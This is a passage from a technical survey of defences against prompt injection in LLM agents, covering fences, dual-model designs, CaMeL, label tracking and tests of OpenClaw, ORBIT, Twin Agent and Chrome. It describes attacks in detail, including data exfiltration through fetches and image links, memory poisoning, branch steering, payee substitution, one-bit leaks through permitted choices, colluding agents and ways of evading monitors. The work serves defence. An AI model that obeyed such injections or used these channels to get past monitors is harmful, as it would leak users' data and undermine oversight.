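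An agent can also be secure even when its model follows an injected instruction. Suppose the calendar assistant answers meeting requests from anyone, and an attacker emails it an instruction to send the user's free times. If it complies, the attacker learns only what they could have learned by asking for a meeting.

Dongol's definition, relative security, compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data, some message to the reference agent would let the attacker do so too.

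The calendar assistant passes this test. It would fail if it also held a password reset code and an injection made it add the code to its reply, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

The definition can be too lenient because the attacker may send the reference agent any message. Suppose an agent's plan is to tell people whether they have guessed a secret number. Each honest answer reveals little, but for any two possible numbers, some guess would tell them apart. The definition therefore counts the agent as secure even if an injection makes it reveal the whole number. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this case.

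The theory covers only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content, not the common design Willison described, in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

### When to take a tool away

One of Dongol's examples is an agent that looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't require it. An injection in the email makes the agent fetch a web address containing the account number, which gives the number to the attacker. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the real agent is insecure.

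A rule called a fence prevents this by making the monitor revoke the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still follow the injected instruction and request the page, but the monitor blocks the call. Alice still gets her summary because the plan doesn't use the fetch tool.

The timing of a fence matters. In another set of examples, the plan itself calls a lock that disables the send tool for the rest of the run. The three versions differ only in when they do this:

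- The late lock comes after the agent has read the email and then a secret. An injection can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- The middle lock comes after the email but before the secret. The secret is safe, but an injection can still send private data that the agent kept from an earlier session.
- The early lock comes before the email. By the time the agent reads an injection, it can no longer send anything.

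Dongol's fence theorem generalises this. It states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if its first read of untrusted content makes the monitor permanently revoke every tool an injection could call. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Whenever an injection requests a tool, the monitor silently blocks the call and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same for both, so the attacker sees the same messages from each. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem, which also holds for the uniform version.

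The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call. An injection that could run a longer program might copy a secret into text that the plan later sends, without calling any tool itself. The attacker can choose which content the model obeys and when, but that timing can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The theorem covers runs that end, and an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak.

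An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that restoring them is safe if the agent first starts a new session that clears all the untrusted content the model has retained, and if the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. If an old email is still in the context, its instructions can make the model use the restored tool.

The theorem also assumes that every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can see, and that starting a new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted content. Real products can break these assumptions. EchoLeak broke the second, because displaying Copilot's answer made the browser request an image. A 2024 attack on ChatGPT broke the third, because an outside page planted an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory,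 which later conversations then loaded. A fence would stop this attack only if it also treated the memory as untrusted input.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A fence is too strict for an agent that must reply to the emails it reads. The monitor could instead ask the user for approval, but the result depends on what the user approves.

In Dongol's example, Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows one call to the send tool, whatever the message contains. An injection can use that approval first to leak her private data. The monitor then blocks the reply she approved, because the agent has already used its one permitted call. A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness unless the agent sends its planned message before reading untrusted content.

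If Alice instead approves the exact reply, an injection can at most send that reply early. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also time them may learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, because an injected request goes out early only if the two are identical. This leaks much less than sending the data itself.

Jing reached a similar design through testing. His first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an attacker could change the file after approval and run something else. He then tied each approval to the exact bytes that would run. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%.

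An agent limited to approved addresses can still leak a little information. Dongol describes an injection that makes an agent request an approved newsletter page if a secret number is zero, and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor correctly blocks the forbidden page, but an attacker who can see whether a request went out learns whether the number is zero. Paul's attack on Claude also extracted information through the agent's choice of which permitted links to open.

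### What the rules cost

A monitor that refuses every call passes Dongol's security test, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and reveals nothing either. Dongol therefore says that developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. For example, a fence that stops an agent from publishing private code on GitHub would also block a code change that the user wanted the agent to submit after reading a stranger's bug report.

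*CapLite* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, compared five defences on 15 models. The table gives the number of successful attacks, the share of tasks completed under attack and the average amount of text processed per run, which was about 28,000 tokens for an agent with no defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
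| CaMeL | 20 | similar to CapLite | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

The defences that completed more tasks also let more attacks through. The paper attributes this to letting the model write some of its own security rules or plans. CapLite doesn't let the model write either, and it was also the cheapest to run. All the completion rates are low, which may be partly because the models were small, since FIDES did better with a stronger one.

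Other measurements vary widely. Jing's full system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, without clearly reducing attacks. However, the researchers tested their own adaptation of Progent and caution that the result may not apply to other versions.

Filtering sometimes seems to offer a better tradeoff between security and task completion. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% of its newly generated attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. CaMeL, a dual-model design that also checks each tool call, reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, reduced it to 7.5% and completed 90%. The attacks were prepared in advance and did not adapt to the defenses.

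A monitor that asks the user to approve a forbidden call, instead of refusing it, can let the agent finish some tasks that would otherwise fail, but it interrupts the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring both effects by counting the tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. When the limit is zero, this is the number of tasks the agent can complete alone without breaking the rules. An agent that knows the rules can also look for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

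Strict labelling restricts more of an agent's work as a task gets longer, because one piece of restricted data affects the label of everything derived from it. Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it by simulating teams of agents without running any language models. They measured the share of tool calls that involved sensitive data, as a stand-in for the work a monitor might block.

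This share was lower when agents communicated directly than when a central coordinator relayed their messages, because the coordinator picked up the labels of everything it relayed. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also lowered the share, as did using more agents. But with direct links between all the agents, the number of connections to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. None of these arrangements stopped label creep completely.

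Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. FIDES allows something similar for untrusted text. A model without tools reads an email and may answer only yes or no to a question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. A developer can let the main agent act on that answer because a single yes or no can't contain an attacker's instructions, though the attacker can still make the answer wrong.

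## Dual-model designs: one model reads, another acts

FIDES can pass an email to a second model that has no tools and let the main agent use only that model's answer. In April 2023, Willison proposed building a whole assistant this way. An injection in an email can still take over the model that reads it, but only the main agent can act, and it never reads the email.

### What each part receives

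Willison's design consists of a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's requests, plans the work and has the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted input and has no tools. Developers should assume that it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs both models, carries out the tool calls that the privileged model requests and shows results to the user. It also stores each result under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.

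In Willison's example, a user requests a summary of their latest email. The controller passes this request to the privileged model, which responds with a call to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The controller runs the call. The privileged model then outputs an instruction for the quarantined model to summarize VAR1. The controller replaces VAR1 with the email's text, sends the instruction to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. It sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a short introduction followed by VAR2, and the controller replaces VAR2 with the summary and displays the result.

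| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request, the names VAR1 and VAR2, and word that each step has finished | Request any tool |
| Quarantined model | The instruction to summarise and the full email | Write text |
| Controller | Everything | Follow its fixed code |

Suppose the email tells the assistant to delete the user's mail. The quarantined model may follow this instruction and write a correctly formatted deletion request, but the controller treats anything it writes as the summary. The user would see a strange summary, and no mail would be deleted. This is stricter than OpenSSH, where the exposed process can send requests to the monitor, because the quarantined model can only respond to requests from the privileged model.

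The protection depends on keeping the quarantined model's text away from the privileged model, because an injection could make the quarantined model write a new injection. Passing the text through more models doesn't make it safe. Willison allows one exception, where the controller may pass on an answer after checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Such answers resemble the yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

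### Willison's verdict

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use. The complexity worried him most. Developers would want to add features, and a single mistake, such as an error message that quoted the email, could let untrusted text reach the privileged model and waste all the other work.

The design also doesn't stop an injection from deceiving the user, who reads what the quarantined model wrote. Willison describes a summary that contains private data in an unreadable encoding, with instructions to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. Users can also copy untrusted text into a request themselves, and the privileged model then treats it as their own words. Willison distrusted AI filters but thought one might be useful for warning users about such tricks, since a false alarm would do little harm.

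The summary could even leak data without the user's help. If the quarantined model summarises 20 emails together, an injection in one of them can make the model put the contents of the others into an image address, as in EchoLeak. So the controller must still restrict links and images in what it displays.

### Wrong values in a correct plan

Two years later, Willison learned of another flaw from Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL, which builds on his design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) repeats the paper's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

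The privileged model can't read the notes, so it plans to have the quarantined model extract the name and the address, then to fetch and send the document. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the correct plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow includes the values the calls use, such as an address. A dual-model design that fixes its plan in advance protects the control flow but not the data flow.

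An attack on the data flow doesn't need a hidden instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep data between requests, points out that an attacker can supply their own bank account as the destination for a payment. Training the quarantined model to ignore instructions wouldn't help, because the model would be correctly reporting the account number in the document.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) considers what an attacker gains from changing a value. It judges an agent's actions by comparing them with those of a reference agent that never obeys untrusted input, as Dongol's earlier paper did for leaks. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that changes the payee to Mallory, the attacker, is not a violation, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her. An injection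 that makes the agent send a second payment or delete the email is a violation, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either.

A dual-model design would prevent the second payment and the deletion, because neither is in the plan. It would not prevent the change of payee, so the user would still lose the money. The change passes Dongol's test because the weakness is in the plan itself, which lets whoever wrote the invoice choose the payee. Dongol says developers should fix such weaknesses in the plan. For example, the plan could take the payee's account from the user's saved contacts.

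An attacker can fit more into a longer value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. An injection could make the model hide private data in the draft using invisible characters, or add instructions aimed at the user's coworkers.

But even a wrong yes or no can be serious. Dongol models a support desk where a language model checks each customer's credential, and an injection makes the model accept anyone. The compromised desk still passes separate tests for leaks and for unwanted actions, because different runs of the reference agent can account for each. It fails Dongol's stricter test, relative robustness, which requires the same runs to account for both.

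### Trust labels on variables

Trust labels can stop an agent from using a wrong value. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program labels each variable according to its sources, much as FIDES does. An address extracted from untrusted notes is therefore labeled untrusted, and an injection that changes the address can't change that label. A rule can then require the user's approval before the agent sends the document to any address the user doesn't already trust.

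The label doesn't show whether the address is wrong, so the agent has to ask about Bob's real address too if it isn't on the user's list. Someone has to write and maintain the rules. Even so, Willison was more positive about CaMeL than about earlier defences because it doesn't rely on another model to detect attacks. He also noted that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own device, which improves privacy because the company hosting the privileged model doesn't need to receive the emails.

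Labels can also protect private data. Dongol tests this with a plan that reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends it to the attacker. The real agent and the reference agent run the same plan and differ only in the quarantined model's answers. The answer depends only on the email in the reference agent, while in the real agent the attacker decides how it depends on the email and the notes.

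Without labels, the agent leaks the notes. The injection makes the quarantined model quote them in its reply, and the agent then sends them using only the tool calls in its plan.

In the labelled version, the notes are private and the email is public. The reply is based on both, so it is labelled private and the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this plan is secure whatever the quarantined model outputs, but only because the monitor blocks every reply, including legitimate ones. The plan would be more useful if it based the reply on the email alone, because the reply would then be public and the monitor could allow it.

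The labelled agent can also leak if the attacker sees the monitor's refusals. A log or error message that contains the refused text may reveal the notes, but one that names only the refused tool is harmless in this example.

### How a choice can carry a secret

Dongol then changes the plan so that it never sends the quarantined model's answer, and only uses it to decide whether to send the attacker a 1 or a 0. Both numbers are in the plan from the start and are public, so either message passes the label check. But the agent leaks again, because an injection can make the answer depend on the notes. The attacker might receive a 1 if the notes mention a particular fact and a 0 if they don't.

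A message carries information whenever its recipient knows that it could have been different. The number 1 is not secret, but the agent's reason for sending 1 rather than 0 may be. A choice among *n* messages can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two can reveal at most one bit. A plan with 14 such choices could reveal a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 PINs.

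CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. In this plan, the 1 and the 0 would both become private, because the agent chose between them using a private answer. Dongol says the mode is designed to prevent this kind of leak but does not test it. The mode would probably also block some harmless messages, since the label doesn't show whether an injection affected the answer.

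An attacker can use a branch in the plan to cause an action as well as to leak data. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They built a dual-model agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. Its privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for every situation it expects. The resulting plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the agent's plans were alternatives that it didn't need on a given run.

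During the task, the quarantined model reads the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible and where to click to close it. An attacker can put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. If the quarantined model mistakes it for a real one, the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's website. The plan already included a click on a cookie banner, so the attack adds no action to it.

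Labels are hard to use here. A rule can check an email's recipient, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Clicking the same position could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues instead considered comparing the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, or asking another model to check it. They designed attacks on both checks, and expect any such defence to work only some of the time.

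### Six design patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-model design among six patterns for building safer agents. All six aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

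| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Any task that needs the model to read the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted input | Choosing the next step from what the last one found | Change the values in planned calls |
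| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's results by name | Letting the acting model read and respond to the text | Corrupt the quarantined model's answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks that the model can't program in advance | Corrupt the values the program uses |
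| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Details that the model didn't carry over from the request | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-model design, and code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses, is a more general version. Context minimisation mainly defends against attacks by the user. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system first turns the request into a database search for current offers, then deletes the request, so the model that writes the answer never sees it.

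A user might ask a file assistant to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into one folder. An action selector would be safe, but the developer would have to write the search in advance, which loses most of the benefit of using a language model. With plan then execute, the agent could commit to using only a search command and a move command, but an injection might still make it use those commands to find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

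With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is about tax. Malicious text in a file can then cause that file to be moved to the wrong place, but it can't affect the other files.

Restricting answers is harder when the agent needs more than a yes or no. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model reduce outside documentation to a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) wondered whether a function name of even 30 characters could lead the agent to do something harmful. A strict format limits what an attacker can write, but less tightly than a fixed list of categories.

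Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about splitting an email assistant this way than Willison was in 2023. They expect the assistant to remain just as useful for most purposes, because it shouldn't take new instructions from other people's emails anyway. But sometimes the user wants the text to determine what the agent does, for example when they ask it to carry out the steps in a document. Foerster and colleagues consider such tasks a fundamental limitation of dual-model designs.

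*Twin Agent* (2026) tries to keep more of this flexibility. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts on them. Developers can trade usefulness against security by changing how much the hints may contain. The design did well in the paper's own tests but offers no formal guarantee. Because the hints come from a model that has read untrusted input, the design relaxes the rule that Willison considered crucial.

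### LLMbda: isolation written into the program

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues against building a fixed split between two models into an agent's architecture. FIDES has a security proof, but only for one agent loop. CaMeL is more flexible because its privileged model can write many different programs, but it has no comparable proof. The paper argues that developers don't need a fixed split if the programming language tracks labels and lets each program control what goes into a model's context.

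LLMbda is a lambda calculus, a very small programming language based on functions, with extra commands for conversations with a model. A program can send a prompt, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or fork it, which means working in a temporary copy and then returning to the original. As in FIDES, labels record trust and secrecy, and a model's replies, including any code it writes, take on the labels of everything in the conversation.

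A program creates a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and having the model read the email there, so the email never enters the main conversation. Another program could isolate its work differently, and the same label rules would apply.

In one example, the quarantined conversation sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The category is untrusted because it came from reading the email, so the tool for sending mail rejects it. The program therefore checks that the category is on the list and then marks it as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Endorsement is a visible command, so a reviewer can find every place where the program relaxes a label.

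Label tracking is easy to get wrong, and Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL that resembles Dongol's branching plan. In a simplified version, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich and erases the note if the customer's secret bank balance is low. It then sends an email only if the note is still there. If the balance is high, the program skips erasing the note, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret and allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak through a conversation by stopping a program that tries to change a public conversation based on a secret.

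Its labels would also catch Dongol's branching plan. Anything a program computes inside a branch gets the label of the condition, so the 1 and the 0 would both be labeled secret, and a tool that checks for secrets would not send either.

### What the theorem covers

Garby and colleagues prove that hidden data cannot affect what an observer sees, except by changing whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsement, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof checker Lean verified it. The software that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that its behavior matches the mathematical description.

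Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees result *q* from two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or stop when it breaks a rule. The theorem states that some third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, satisfies μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*.

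If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing. If it sometimes fails to finish, the two sets can differ, but only by a limited amount:

½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities of not finishing from each starting point. If these are 2% and 4%, for example, the difference is at most 3%.

A small leak like this can become serious if an attacker can make the agent retry repeatedly. CaMeL retries failed plans using ordinary code that its labels don't cover. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues avoided this in their agent, Randori, by writing the retry loop in LLMbda. Randori first tests and corrects its plan on made-up data, then runs it on the real data.

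A second theorem shows that endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, can't cause a secret to leak, whatever untrusted input the attacker supplies. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will act correctly on the endorsed data. Like FIDES, the system depends on correct labels, and the model that writes the plan may endorse too much.

Garby and colleagues' tests of Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks also showed how much of the protection comes from the split itself. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed, so stopping the attack required another defense, such as labels.

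The split failed in one of the supposedly easy cases when CaMeL ran without its label rules. The user had asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly. Its privileged model wrote a program that read the instructions one by one and had a branch for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose which tools the program called, even though the program never changed.

Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. Randori had endorsed the contents, so the payment passed the label check. Without endorsement, the labels blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked the payment the user wanted.

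## Separation tested in working agents: OpenClaw, ORBIT and Chrome

Willison's design and CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the model that acts, which makes their agents less useful. Several systems from 2026 let some of that text through so that the acting model can respond to what an email or web page contains. Their resistance to injection depends on how much text gets through, which model writes it and whether anything checks it.

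### Two agents in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building agents with many tools. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) used it to split an email assistant into two agents. One agent, the reader, reads the emails and has a single tool, which stores a summary. The other, the actor, can send email but sees only the stored summary. The platform enforces this split, so even a persuasive injection can't make the reader send anything.

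They tested a second defence, in which the agent writes its summary in JSON, with named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. A short program then searches the summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases common in injections.

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest whose participants wrote emails to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. From 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different emails that had worked in the contest's first phase. They tried these on a single, undefended agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, then tested the defences on the 649 that still worked.

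| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents without JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON | 0 | 0% |

Many attacks succeeded with JSON alone because the agent that read the hostile email could still send messages. JSON alone did worst against attacks seeking budget figures, 28.3% of which succeeded. Separating the agents stopped nearly all attacks, even though the actor still read text based on the hostile emails. Cheng and Tsao think an injected instruction loses its effect once it arrives as a short report of what an email said. With separate agents, two attacks succeeded without JSON and none with it, a difference too small to show that JSON helped.

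Cheng and Tsao's choice of attacks makes the improvement look larger than it was. They tested the pair of agents only on the 649 emails that had already succeeded against the single agent, so the single agent's attack success rate was bound to be 100%. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, some of those emails would probably have failed against the single agent on a second try. Cheng and Tsao also report a success rate of 0.009% for the pair across all 22,899 emails. This assumes that every email that failed against the single agent would also have failed against the pair, which they did not test.

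None of the attacks was adapted to the defence. The contestants had written them for a single-agent assistant that used older models, so they had no reason to write an email whose instructions would survive being summarised. Such an email may be possible. In the full design, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained injected content. The program that checked for this content recorded it but let every summary through, so the zero in the table doesn't depend on blocking.

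The experiment did not measure how many ordinary tasks the two agents completed. The benchmark's task was to summarise emails, so a correct run never needed the sending tool. An assistant that answers emails would have to act on the summary, including its action-items field, which an outsider can influence. If the checking program blocked suspicious summaries, it would also reject a harmless one that quoted a colleague's email address.

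The tools are therefore strictly separated, but an attacker's text can still reach the actor. Cheng and Tsao write that the actor never receives raw injection content, whatever the model does. This is true of the original email, but a reader under an attacker's control could copy the email's instructions into its summary.

### ORBIT's free-text summaries

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing attacks and defences on groups of agents. One of its defences is a dual-model design. A quarantined model summarises the result of every tool call, and the acting model reads the summary instead of the original.

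The quarantined model has instructions to describe any commands in the text neutrally instead of following them, copy only plain facts such as filenames and numbers, and add a warning if the text looks suspicious. No software checks whether it has followed these instructions before the acting model reads the summary.

ORBIT's separation is weaker than passing variables because the acting model reads whatever the quarantined model wrote, which breaks the rule against showing that raw text to the privileged model. In Willison's design, the acting model sees only a name such as VAR1, even if an injection completely takes over the quarantined model. ORBIT's defence works only if the quarantined model resists the injection or the acting model resists what gets through. The same model usually fills both roles, so an attack that works on one may well work on the other.

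In exchange, the acting model can change its plan based on what it finds. A coding agent, for example, can read a summary of a failed test and decide which file to open next, which it couldn't do if it received only a variable's name.

The table compares the attack success rates of this defence and of ORBIT's monitor, a small model that judges each action separately.

| Attack | No defence | Dual-model | Monitor |
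|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful browsing requests (Qwen3-235B) | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| Requests for malware (GPT-4o) | 11.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| One compromised coding agent (GPT-5.4) | 72% | 48% | 12% |
| Colluding coding agents (GPT-5.4) | 30% | 24% | 30% |

Each coding result comes from 50 runs. The fall from 72% to 48% is fairly large, but the confidence intervals overlap and the paper does not mark it as statistically significant. The fall from 30% to 24% could easily be due to chance.

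A dual-model design isn't meant to stop any of these attacks. In the first two rows, the harmful request comes from the user. In the last two, the attacker has put instructions to hide security flaws in code into the agents' own prompts, and a summary of tool results can't remove instructions that didn't come through a tool. ORBIT can also run indirect prompt injections, but Hagag and colleagues did not include them in these experiments, so the results give little evidence of how well the summaries would stop a hostile web page. The attacks also followed fixed templates, which the researchers say probably makes the defences look better than they are.

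The loss in performance is clearer. With no attack under way, the agents resolved about 56% of the coding issues without a defence and 47% with the summaries. When the same tasks were compared with and without the defence, the loss was 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). Hagag and colleagues attribute the loss to information the summaries left out. They found no measurable loss on these tasks from any of the other defences they tested.

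### Twin Agent's short hints

ORBIT's quarantined model has to summarise a tool result without knowing which detail the acting model will need. *Twin Agent* addresses this by letting its Explore Agent, which reads the untrusted input, see everything the acting agent has done so far. The Explore Agent then only has to supply what is missing for the next step, in a hint of at most 100 characters for coding tasks or 200 for office tasks. A language-model detector blocks hints that look like injections, and the acting agent has instructions not to treat hints as commands.

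The design relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. If that holds, the channel has room for a useful hint but usually not for a working injection. The table shows the results with fixed attacks.

| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (GPT-5.2) | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Split, no communication | 0% | 0% |
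| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The split agent without communication is a weak comparison. It had to fix a bug without reading the bug report or learning anything about it, so its complete failure is unsurprising. CaMeL is a better comparison, though the researchers allowed it only three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, which lowered its score from about 35%. Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo also doesn't show that completion of the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

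The researchers then designed an adaptive attack against the coding agent. They used a language model to search for short hints that would make the acting agent delete a file or write an unwanted one. They then added an instruction to the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and it did so every time. The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 tasks, or 4.7% of the 232.

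When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked, so its success depended partly on chance. But an attacker can file many bug reports and so get many chances. The researchers also did not refine their attack over a whole task, because of the expense.

The hint reopens the channel that a strict dual-model design closes. A yes or no carries one bit, while 100 characters chosen from the 95 on an English keyboard could carry about 657. The length limit applies to each hint separately, so an attacker might spread an instruction over several steps. In the researchers' tests, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but let more attacks succeed. Running the two agents with hints of up to 100 characters cost about twice as much as running one.

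The coding version also isolates only the bug report. The acting agent reads the project's files and the output of its commands directly, which is safe only if no outsider has written hostile text into them. A team that accepts code from strangers can't assume this.

### How Chrome checks its browsing agent

Auto browse in Google's Chrome browser lets the Gemini model click, type and move between websites for a user. Parker (2025) described its protections on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The design draws partly on dual-model research and on CaMeL, but the model that plans the actions also reads the web pages. Parker accepts that this planner is "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection".

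Chrome instead isolates a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but not the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't use a web page to give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to propose another, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

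The critic does much the same job as the OpenSSH monitor, but it relies on a language model's judgement instead of fixed rules. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes words the planner wrote, such as the text of a message, an injection could reach the critic through the planner. The critic may also approve a plausible action with a wrong value. For example, if a page tricks the planner into choosing a dishonest seller, adding that seller's item to the basket still fits the user's request to buy it.

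ORBIT's monitor, which checks one action at a time, greatly reduced the success of a compromised coding agent. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents recovered by trying something else. It had no effect on colluding agents, because each of their actions looked harmless on its own. An injection that works through several ordinary-looking steps might get past Chrome's critic in the same way.

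Chrome also limits the websites the agent can use. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. An agent that works across several sites can carry data between them, which bypasses this policy. For each task, Parker's design therefore keeps one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also click and type. A separate function that doesn't see web content decides which sites the task needs. Chrome can then hide everything else from the planner, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page.

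A fixed rule also limits model-written web addresses to known, public ones, to prevent the kind of leak that Anthropic's rule for Claude was meant to stop.

The lists keep data within a task's sites but don't control how it moves between them. If a task involves the user's mailbox and a public forum, an attacker could still use an injection on the forum to tell the agent to post something from the mailbox, and the lists would allow it. The critic, the user or a classifier that checks each page for injections would have to stop it.

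Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model can't read the password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites, but it relies partly on models to recognise other consequential actions, so it may miss some of those actions.

### What Google has released and what outsiders found

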